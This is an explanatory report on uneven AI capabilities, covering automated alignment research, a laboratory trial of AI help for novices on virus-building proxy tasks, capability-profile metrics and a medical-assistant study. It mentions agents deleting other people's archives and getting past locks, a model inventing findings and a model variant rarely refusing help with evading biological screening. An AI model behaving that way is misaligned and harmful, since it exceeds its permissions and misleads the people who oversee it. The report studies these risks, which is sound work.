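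Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how automating alignment research could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise. In their scenario, agents make systematic errors on these tasks, and neither people nor other agents notice. Developers then trust a safety assessment that contains the errors and release a dangerous system. They would be worse off than if the research had plainly failed, because after a plain failure they would at least know they had no solution.

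Put together, these concerns form an argument with four premises:

1. Using powerful technology well depends on some judgements that nobody can check quickly.
2. AI speeds up checkable work more than it improves those judgements.
3. People cannot supply the missing judgement fast enough.
4. AI systems will not supply it in time either.

If all four are true, society's ability to do things will grow faster than its ability to decide which of them to do.

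The first premise rests mostly on argument. Chen and colleagues show that some safety problems are checkable, and people have learned to handle many technologies by making mistakes and correcting them. That works as long as they can notice the mistakes and survive them. It would not work if they gave lasting control to an AI system that later proved untrustworthy. Someone can think a few decisions are like this without accepting Dai's claims about the long-term future, but we can't find out by experiment how many there will be.

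### Do checkable fields advance faster?

The contrast between the two uses of Opus 4.8 supports the second premise. The model made progress on every problem when it had a score to guide it, but on open-ended questions it produced well-engineered papers that experts rejected. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

AI has improved quickly at research tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data from a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark 15 months later. This fits the earlier explanation that models get good at whatever they can practise with automatic rewards.

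Easy checks do not guarantee progress, however. In the software company, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44 percent in newer codebases but by only about 12 percent in older ones, which was not statistically significant, even though changes to the older code could also be tested and reversed. The need for computing power or, outside software, for physical experiments may also slow progress.

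A more serious weakness in the evidence is that Kirgis and colleagues measured judgement at one point in time, while the premise concerns rates of improvement. A large gap today could be widening or closing. The little evidence on change over time suggests that judgement is improving. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared models with its researchers on choosing the next step in a research session. The best model made the better choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a form of research judgement, but it is a much smaller decision than abandoning a whole project, which was where the agents in the shadowed NeurIPS studies failed. Nobody has yet given successive models the same set of open-ended questions and had experts grade the results.

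### Can people supply the judgement?

The researchers who rejected the agents' papers show that human experts can still spot bad research, but they knew the questions unusually well. Ordinary peer review is much less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

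More papers will make this harder. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a review committee can read in a full cycle. This is a position paper, so the claim illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. Good prose used to signal months of work, and it no longer does. But AI-written research is not always fluent. Both reviewers found the agents' own papers hard to read.

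On the other hand, agents that take over the engineering leave researchers more time for judgement. One specialist might also design a test for thousands of automated experiments, as Chen and colleagues did with their benchmarks. If the test reliably rejects bad results, people don't have to inspect every one. This works less well when designing the test is the hard part.

People could also slow production to the pace of review. The software company approved many changes without human review, but it could have accepted fewer changes instead. Whether organisations will do this under competition depends on their incentives. OpenAI's recent experience suggests that slowing one project may not slow the whole organisation. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power it assigned to training experiments with Astra-class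 models fell by 59 percent, but experiments with other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

### Can AI improve its own judgement?

If AI can judge research as well as produce it, the third premise matters much less. AI already does some useful reviewing. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged 82 percent of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 54 percent of survey respondents at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, found the AI reviews useful. But 49 percent said the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught.

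AI reviewers are also more alike in their criticisms than human reviewers are. In the assessment of Nature-family papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 21 percent of the time, against 3 percent for two human reviewers. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brings in a new perspective, but replacing the panel with several AI reviewers makes the criticism much less varied. If the agents that write papers miss the same errors as the AI reviewers, those errors could pass every stage. Bowkis and colleagues' fear of undetected errors depends on this happening for the questions that matter most, and these studies did not test whether it does.

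Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI judge of research could speed up progress, because developers could use its verdicts as a training reward. Judgement would then become one of the checkable skills. But a flawed judge would teach models to produce work that it rates highly, whether or not the work is good, and the flaw would be hard to notice if people relied on the same judge. A useful first step would be to test whether AI reviewers can tell strong unpublished papers from weak ones.

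For philosophical questions, even that test is hard to build, because experts don't agree on which answers are right. In a later essay on AI and philosophy, Carlsmith adds that a system might be able to reason about such questions in a way that people would endorse on reflection, but not be inclined to do so. Making the system more capable of such reasoning would not fix this, because the problem would be its inclination.

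## Whether a weakness can hold a dangerous strength back: the case of biology

In most cases so far, a weakness made a strength more dangerous. A weakness can also get in the way of harm, as when Claude's invented findings slowed down the attackers who used it for espionage. Some people conclude that uneven systems are safer than evenly capable ones. They argue that causing a catastrophe takes many different abilities, so a system that lacks one can't do it, however good it is at the rest.

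Biology is a good field for testing this argument. AI models outscore experts on some written biology tests, but making a virus also takes physical work that a chatbot can't do. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project or released a pathogen. But researchers can measure how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

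### Two opposite effects of being uneven

Morris and colleagues describe how a weakness could make a strength either more or less dangerous. A system might be superhuman at programming or science but have little awareness of context, and so pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. But a very uneven system may also be a specialist that can't carry out a plan across several domains without people to fill the gaps. They think such a specialist arguably carries less risk of escaping human control than an evenly capable system.

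The two claims are compatible because they concern different weaknesses. A golem lacks an ability that would have stopped the harm, so repairing that weakness makes it safer. The specialist becomes more dangerous when its weakness is repaired, because it lacks an ability that the harm requires. A single score for how uneven a system's abilities are therefore can't show whether its weaknesses protect anyone.

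The same weakness can do both, since invented findings like Claude's would also mislead an honest security team looking for vulnerabilities in its own network.

The argument about the specialist works best for a system acting by itself. If the system needs people to fill its gaps, they may notice that something is wrong and refuse. But in deliberate misuse, the person filling the gaps wants the harm, so the weakness protects the public only if that person also lacks the ability and can't get it elsewhere.

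### Why one weak step can block a plan

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera uses a short calculation to show how the difficulty of building a weapon could still offer protection. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 50 percent chance of working, the whole plan succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Olvera argues that AI mostly helps with research and planning, so the overall odds remain extremely low for an unskilled person without substantial resources.

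The calculation looks different when the steps are uneven. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan has five steps. Four succeed with probability 0.95 and one with probability 0.05:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

| Invented figures | Four strong steps | Weak step | Whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 each | 0.05 | 4% |
| Strong steps made perfect | 1.00 each | 0.05 | 5% |
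| Weak step improved | 0.95 each | 0.50 | 41% |

Perfecting all four strong steps adds only one percentage point to the plan's chance of success. Raising the weak step's chance of success to 50% makes the plan ten times as likely to succeed. Someone who tracked only the system's most impressive abilities would miss this loss of protection, because those abilities would not have changed.

The calculation assumes a single attempt. If someone could repeat the weak step, and each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of working, 14 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Repetition takes time and materials, and the person has to recognise a failure before trying again, but a weakness that only makes a step slow still offers less protection than one that makes it impossible.

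Real steps aren't independent either. A careful worker is likely to do well at several of them, so multiplying average success rates can understate how often the most able people complete every step.

### What beginners achieved in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help beginners complete a real sequence of laboratory tasks. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

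For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours every weekday. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them how to do the five tasks. These modelled stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

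The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance could produce. Across the two groups, about 94 percent of participants failed, so AI did not remove whatever was holding beginners back.

The detailed results were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

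After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives probabilities for the size of an effect. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate drop in the chance of success to more than a doubling. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 percent.

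The trial couldn't narrow this down because so few people completed all three tasks. Active Site's own account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains that the chance of completing all three is the product of the chances for each, so one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. The team later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted much higher success rates, 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

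### Skilled hands or bad advice?

A natural explanation is that the beginners lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people learn by doing a job rather than reading about it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. If hands-on skill was the barrier, a better chatbot might not help much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a second barrier by reading the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of those went on to succeed, so nearly four in five appeared to have failed for lack of practical skill.

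But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for people with a workable plan was therefore 41 percent instead of 21 percent.

If everyone who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because people who followed bad advice might also have been worse at the practical work. Still, choosing the materials could be done entirely on a computer, so part of what held the beginners back was a fault in the models.

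In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". GPT-4's convincing errors harmed the consultants who relied on it, but in a weapons project such errors would protect the public. Beginners are especially likely to be misled because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

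On computer-based biology problems, AI helped beginners much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tests.

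The models often did better alone than with beginners using them. Hindustan Times reports that experts averaged 22 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting and beginners with AI averaged 28 percent, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. These figures come from separate studies with different models, but they suggest that the person using a model can hold it back even when the task involves no physical work.

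### What the trial can say about newer models

The trial gives a starting point for measuring progress but not an estimate for today's models. METR (2026) published an assessment by one of the trial's senior authors, who notes that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models cope better with badly written questions and no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the researchers had found. They expect that future trials could find a larger benefit.

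People may also get better at using AI. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough.

The trial was easier than a real project in other ways. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies, they did the tasks separately, and some tasks were simplified. Success in the trial would therefore not have shown that a beginner could build a virus unaided.

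More recent model tests are also hard to interpret. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in the biology scores of OpenAI's latest flagship model, with no clear jump. That is mildly reassuring, but benchmarks mostly measure abilities in which models are already strong. As the invented chain shows, risk could rise considerably while those scores stayed flat if a model improved at a weak step that the tests left out.

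METR points out that the trial addresses only one threat, a beginner using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. It does not test whether AI helps experts develop something new. That would require a different study, which would be harder to design and need closer supervision.

### Who or what supplies the missing ability

The most direct way to make up for a model's weakness is for a person to supply the missing skill. If a model can plan an experiment but can't handle a pipette, someone with laboratory training can do the physical work. How much protection the weakness provides therefore depends on who uses the model, and one that is nearly useless to a beginner can be valuable to a specialist. A threat can also grow when a group recruits someone with the missing skill, even if the technology stays the same.

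Tools can supply physical ability too. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. Making a protein in an automated laboratory is very different from building a weapon, and few people have access to such a facility. But the example shows that people can make up for a language model's lack of physical ability by connecting it to equipment, without retraining it.

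A general chatbot may be able to use specialised biology programs to design or analyse molecules in ways it may not manage alone. Assessing the chatbot by itself would miss what it can do with them. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) studied whether language-model agents can choose and use these programs, and concluded that agents' design abilities warrant targeted testing.

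Developers can also use one of a system's strengths to make up for a weakness. A model with no lasting memory, for example, can reread a very long record of its work each time. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) and warn that they make a system look more generally capable than it is. But even a clumsy, narrow workaround can still be dangerous if it gets one harmful plan past the step that was blocking it.

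Developers may fix the weakness in the next release. They have good reasons to do this, because a model that gives correct laboratory advice is more useful to medical researchers. They could make the change without thinking of it as adding a dangerous ability. A company that relied on the weakness in its safety assessment would have to notice that it can no longer do so.

These sources of help are also places to put checks. A robotic laboratory can examine its customers' requests, and the provider of a specialised program can control who uses it. These checks keep working after a model improves, as long as the person still needs the outside help.

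### Harms that need fewer abilities

The argument that a weakness offers protection assumes that every dangerous plan is a long chain of steps. However, Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow expertise in one dangerous field can be enough, since a malicious expert needs only a model with powerful biological abilities. It also predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

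The trial doesn't contradict this, since its participants were beginners. But the example shows that although the model may need few abilities, the expert still has to supply the many others the plan requires. METR says researchers have yet to test how much the model would add in such a case. Other harms take fewer steps. For example, a persuasive chatbot can leave someone with a false belief in a single conversation.

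Other routes to the same harm also matter. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that *risk pathway*, but say that assessors must examine alternative routes before making claims about the overall risk. Suppose the invented five-step plan succeeds 4 percent of the time, and each step of an unrelated two-step route succeeds half the time. The short route then succeeds 25 percent of the time, so blocking the long one would barely reduce the total risk.

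A system's weakness is therefore reassuring only if assessors have correctly identified what the harm requires. They will overestimate the danger if they overlook a necessary ability that the system lacks, and they will be falsely reassured by a low score on an ability that they wrongly consider essential. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify and that it is even harder to tell whether AI is lowering them. It quotes the researcher David Manheim, who thinks attacks are rare partly because most people don't want to commit them. A shortage of willing attackers is separate from any weakness in AI systems, and testing a model can't show how long that shortage will last.

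### How developers judge the risk

Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for help with novel weapons. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous where known weapons are concerned, and has to rely on safeguards. Its judgement about novel weapons still depends partly on what the model can't do.

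In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, although it judged that this model had not reached CB-2 either. Resources matter partly because a well-funded group can hire people and buy equipment to handle the steps a model is weak at, so it gets more out of the model's strengths than a beginner would.

Once a weakness stops protecting people, safety depends more on whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether filters catch the ones it doesn't refuse. A model's tendency to refuse can change from one version to the next while its ability stays the same. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused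 every such request. Every variant with the full set of safeguards intended for release refused all of these requests, so in this test the other safeguards made up for the missing refusals.

Laboratory trials would show more directly whether beginners still fail, but they are slow and expensive. According to METR, this one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmark tests are still a reliable guide. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters probably took months to develop.

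## Measuring a capability profile

To find a critical mismatch in advance, assessors need a capability profile that shows the system's abilities on comparable scales. Raw test scores aren't directly comparable. A system that scores 80 percent in mathematics and 60 percent in law may not be weaker at law, because the law questions may have been harder.

Morris and colleagues propose to solve this by comparing the system with people on each ability. They illustrate the method with only two abilities and leave measuring full profiles to later research.

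### Comparing a system with people

An assessor first chooses a list of abilities. Psychologists have lists of about ten to twenty broad human abilities, such as memory and reasoning. These lists are short enough to take in at a glance, but they may omit abilities that people don't have, and nobody has shown that high scores on the listed abilities predict useful work by an AI system. Practical skills such as programming are easier to interpret, but lists of them can be long, and one European catalogue has about 14,000 entries. An assessor could also list the tasks for which people already use AI, although such a list always lags behind how people currently use it.

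This choice limits which mismatches the assessor can find. A list of professional skills would probably include finding flaws in software, but it might well omit noticing that a computer belongs to somebody else, which is where several of the security-testing agents went wrong.

The assessor then chooses the people to compare the system with, either a representative sample of adults or a group of experts. Experts are often the better choice for safety questions. A system that is better than the average adult at breaking into computers may still be harmless, because the average adult can't do it.

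The comparison itself uses a *z-score*:

z = (system's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. A z-score of 1 means the system scored one standard deviation above the human average, higher than about 84 percent of people if their scores follow a bell curve.

On tasks that are nearly impossible for people, a competent system could have a z-score in the hundreds, which would dwarf the other scores in its profile. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores, for example at 3 and −3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3. On a bell curve, only about one person in 700 scores that high. They acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and mention an alternative based on medians, which are less sensitive to extreme values.

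Their example compares two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
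| ARC-AGI-1 (visual reasoning) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about two standard deviations better than the competitors at mathematics and one standard deviation worse than ordinary people at visual puzzles.

### The jaggedness index

To summarise a profile in one number, Morris and colleagues take the standard deviation of the system's own z-scores and call it the jaggedness index, J:

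J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of abilities, zᵢ is the clipped score on ability i, and z̄ is the average of those scores. A system that is equally far above people on every ability, or equally far below them, has a J of 0. The highest possible J is the clipping limit, here 3.

With only two abilities, J is half the distance between the two scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 ≈ 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. J fell by about 0.6, so by this measure Google's models became smoother.

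The visual weakness has since disappeared, which shows how quickly a published profile can go out of date. By July 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had verified scores of about 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 (a z-score of about 1.5) for leading models.

It also shows a limit of the tests. Full marks on both would give z-scores of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning, and a J of 0.47. A system that made no mistakes would still count as slightly jagged, because the mathematics test has more room above the human average. The clipping limit of 3 never applies, since even full marks fall below it on both tests.

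The two human groups also differ, since AIME competitors are good at mathematics and the visual puzzles were given to a more general sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary adults averaged one correct AIME answer with a standard deviation of one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would then be 12.2, clipped to 3, and its J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 even though the model had not changed. An assessor can defend comparing a model with experts or with ordinary adults, but a profile that mixes the two makes the abilities measured against experts look weaker than the others.

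### What the index leaves out

J measures how far apart a system's abilities are but not which ones are high. Suppose the storage agent from the first section is scored on making changes to computers and on judging who owns which files. If it scores +2 on making changes and −1 on judgement, its J is 1.5 and its average is 0.5, and both stay the same if the two scores are swapped. With the original scores, the agent gets past locks and deletes other people's archives, while with the scores swapped it gets little done but rarely touches the wrong folder.

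Adding abilities to the list can also hide a dangerous pairing of strength and weakness. Suppose the assessor keeps the scores of +2 and −1 and adds eight abilities that each score 0.5. J falls to 0.67, less than half its previous value, but the agent deletes as many archives as before.

Clipping conceals growth in the abilities that may matter most. If a system's score for hacking rises from 3.5 to 12, the clipped profile shows 3 both times. Without clipping, however, one very large score would dominate J. An assessor can avoid both problems by clipping the scores only when calculating J and publishing the original scores alongside it.

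J can also fall while a model's strengths keep growing. In the Gemini example, J fell although the model's mathematics improved, because its visual reasoning improved more. If every ability rises by one standard deviation, J doesn't change, even if one of them is the skill an attacker needs.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses detail and recommend publishing the whole profile as well. They suggest that large changes in J may be an early sign of safety problems. Such a change could be a good reason to look at the profile again, but the examples above show that a steady or falling J does not justify skipping that check.

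Summarizing a system by its best or worst ability has similar faults. The essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) argues that the best matters more when one success is enough, as in proving a theorem, and the worst matters more when one failure could be catastrophic. It also warns that judging by the worst is less cautious than it sounds, because by the time a very uneven system's weakest ability reaches the human level, its other abilities will be far above that level. Neither extreme identifies a critical mismatch, which depends on a particular pair of abilities that may not include the system's best or worst.

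An overall safety ranking can hide a model's weakness in one category. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2026) tested models on several categories of severe risk and found that no model did best in all of them. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked near the top overall but came last on manipulation.

### Rating the task as well as the system

A profile based on human averages shows how a system compares with people, but not whether it can do a given job. To predict that, an assessor also has to know what the job requires. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADeLe, a method that rates tasks and systems on the same scales.

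Of the 18 scales, eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, and knowing what one does and doesn't know, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two record how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it, since both can make a question harder without requiring more skill. For example, ten easy sums marked as one question are harder to get completely right than one easy sum, though the arithmetic is no more advanced.

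A written guide for each scale describes the levels from 0, where the task doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The team used GPT-4o to apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with their consensus.

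A system then answers the questions. To measure its logical reasoning at level 3, the team looks only at level-3 reasoning questions that don't demand more than level 3 of anything else, so a failure is unlikely to come from another weakness. Success usually declines as the level rises, and the system's ability is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right.

Unlike a percentage, this number should stay much the same when the mix of questions changes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), gives the example of Llama-3.1-405B, which got 62 percent of a set of natural-science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions many times, its percentage would have fallen below 40, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3. The scales also don't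 need a human baseline, so nobody has to decide whether to compare the system with experts or with ordinary adults.

Matching the two profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5 percent on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3 percent on another. The model's reasoning abilities were all between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions on the first test required levels 0 to 2, while those on the second required about 4 and sometimes 5. People who relied on only one test would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model could reason, depending on which test they used.

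The ratings also showed that many benchmarks match their names poorly. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each test covered a good range of difficulty in the ability it was meant to measure and avoided making heavy demands on others. None of the 20 benchmarks did both. A test of medical calculation, for example, depended mainly on finding the relevant details in a patient's notes. An assessor who filled in a profile from benchmark names would record some strengths and weaknesses under the wrong headings.

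To test the predictions, the team trained a simple statistical model to estimate from a question's ratings whether a given system would answer it correctly. The model's score was how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the system got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 15 systems, it scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Two alternatives that used the text of the questions lost more accuracy on new material. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, describes the method as about 88 percent accurate. This seems to be the paper's score of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar questions, which measures how often the model ranked pairs of questions correctly, not the share of its predictions that were correct.

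A capability profile helps find critical mismatches mainly because an assessor can rate what a proposed job demands and see which demands exceed the system's abilities. If a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a job demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the second ability is the likely cause of failure, however strong the third is.

However, ADeLe predicts whether a system will answer correctly, and a system can cause harm while succeeding at its task. If a tester marks the storage agent only on whether it freed enough space, deleting another department's archive counts as a success. ADeLe could predict such failures only if the tester also marked how well the agent judged who owned the files.

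The current version is also weakest where such judgements matter. It covers only written questions, and most of the benchmarks require no understanding of other minds. It has few good questions at level 5 or above, so the scales would need extending for today's strongest systems. The scales measure only abilities, though Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add scales for dispositions, meaning what a system tends to do.

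### How an average hides local error

Even an accurate ability score is an average over many tasks, and a system can be reliable on one task and wrong on the next. Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* explains why a system's users may encounter more of its weaknesses than its published score suggests.

Gans compares the tasks to points along a river and the system's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. Near a pylon, the system can rely on a known answer. Between pylons it has to fill in the answer, and it does so less reliably when the span is long. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80 percent of a walk across the bridge is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

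A person who could tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge on the basis of the first average and refuse it on the basis of the second. Building more pylons doesn't remove the discrepancy:

| | Original bridge | Twice as many pylons |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of the spans | 2 m and 8 m | 1 m and 4 m |
| Average span | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| Average span under the walker | 6.8 m | 3.4 m |
| Share of the walk on long spans | 80% | 80% |

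Everything is safer, but proportionally just as uneven. Gans uses this to explain how systems can improve greatly on benchmarks and still fail in ways that surprise people. When the pylons are placed at random instead of in a regular pattern, the average span under the walker is twice the average of all spans.

The model also has a formula for the error within a span. If a task is at distance a from one pylon and b from the next, the expected squared error is:

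error = (a × b) / (a + b)

The error is zero at each pylon and largest halfway between them. It is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5 in the middle of the 2-metre span and 4 × 4 / 8 = 2 in the middle of the 8-metre span. The average over the whole walk is about 1.1. This is a fair summary for someone who crosses at random, but it is only a little over half the error for someone who always works in the middle of the long span, and it doesn't show where that is.

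The inspection paradox is a problem only when a benchmark counts long and short spans equally. If testers sampled questions the way users bring tasks, the benchmark would give the walker's average. Real users also don't spread their questions evenly, and many will learn to avoid what the system does badly. The span model is useful for reasoning about averages but doesn't provide an estimate of the error in any actual system.

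Gans suggests showing people where the pylons are. Someone who can tell which spans are short can cross only those, and so benefit from a system that would be too risky to use blindly. For a critical mismatch, the equivalent would be a system that stops when it reaches a judgement it is likely to get wrong. Gans also shows that when there are many kinds of task and performance is very uneven, people are slow to learn where the system is reliable, even if they learn as efficiently as possible.

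### Good medical knowledge that didn't reach the patient

In Gans's model, the error depends only on the task, but in ordinary use it also depends on what people tell the system and what they do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose a course of action, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at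 home, which was mostly internet searches.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In a separate test, they replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o told to act as patients with no medical knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
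| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | better than people using the models | no significant difference from people using the models |

The control group, which used internet search, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used the models, even though the models almost always identified one by themselves.

Much of the models' knowledge was lost, both through the questions people asked and through how they used the answers. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, down from 95 percent when they saw the whole scenario. Fewer than 34.5 percent of people then included a relevant condition in their final answer.

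The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out important information, and the person supplied more later in only seven of those. The models made errors too. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Models also suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were correct, and people were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

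A doctor who receives a vague description asks about whatever is missing. The models evidently didn't do this well enough, but an exam or a complete written scenario wouldn't reveal the problem, because both supply the facts in advance. When Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, a model sometimes scored above 80 percent while people using it scored below 20 percent.

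Simulated patients, meant as a cheaper substitute for human participants, did not predict the human results well. They did better overall and varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. When they scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and human results were unrelated. A likely reason is that a language model passes on a written scenario more completely than a worried person would, and interprets another model's reply as intended. If the simulated patient and the assistant share strengths, testing them together won't show what happens when the person lacks those strengths.

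The wrong courses of action in this study don't amount to a critical mismatch, despite the large gap between the models' knowledge and how much it helped participants. The control group chose the wrong course of action about as often without the models, so removing the models' medical knowledge would not have prevented those errors. The naming of conditions is a better candidate, since participants did worse at it with the models than without them. They may have relied on a fluent assistant instead of searching for themselves, but the study did not test that explanation.

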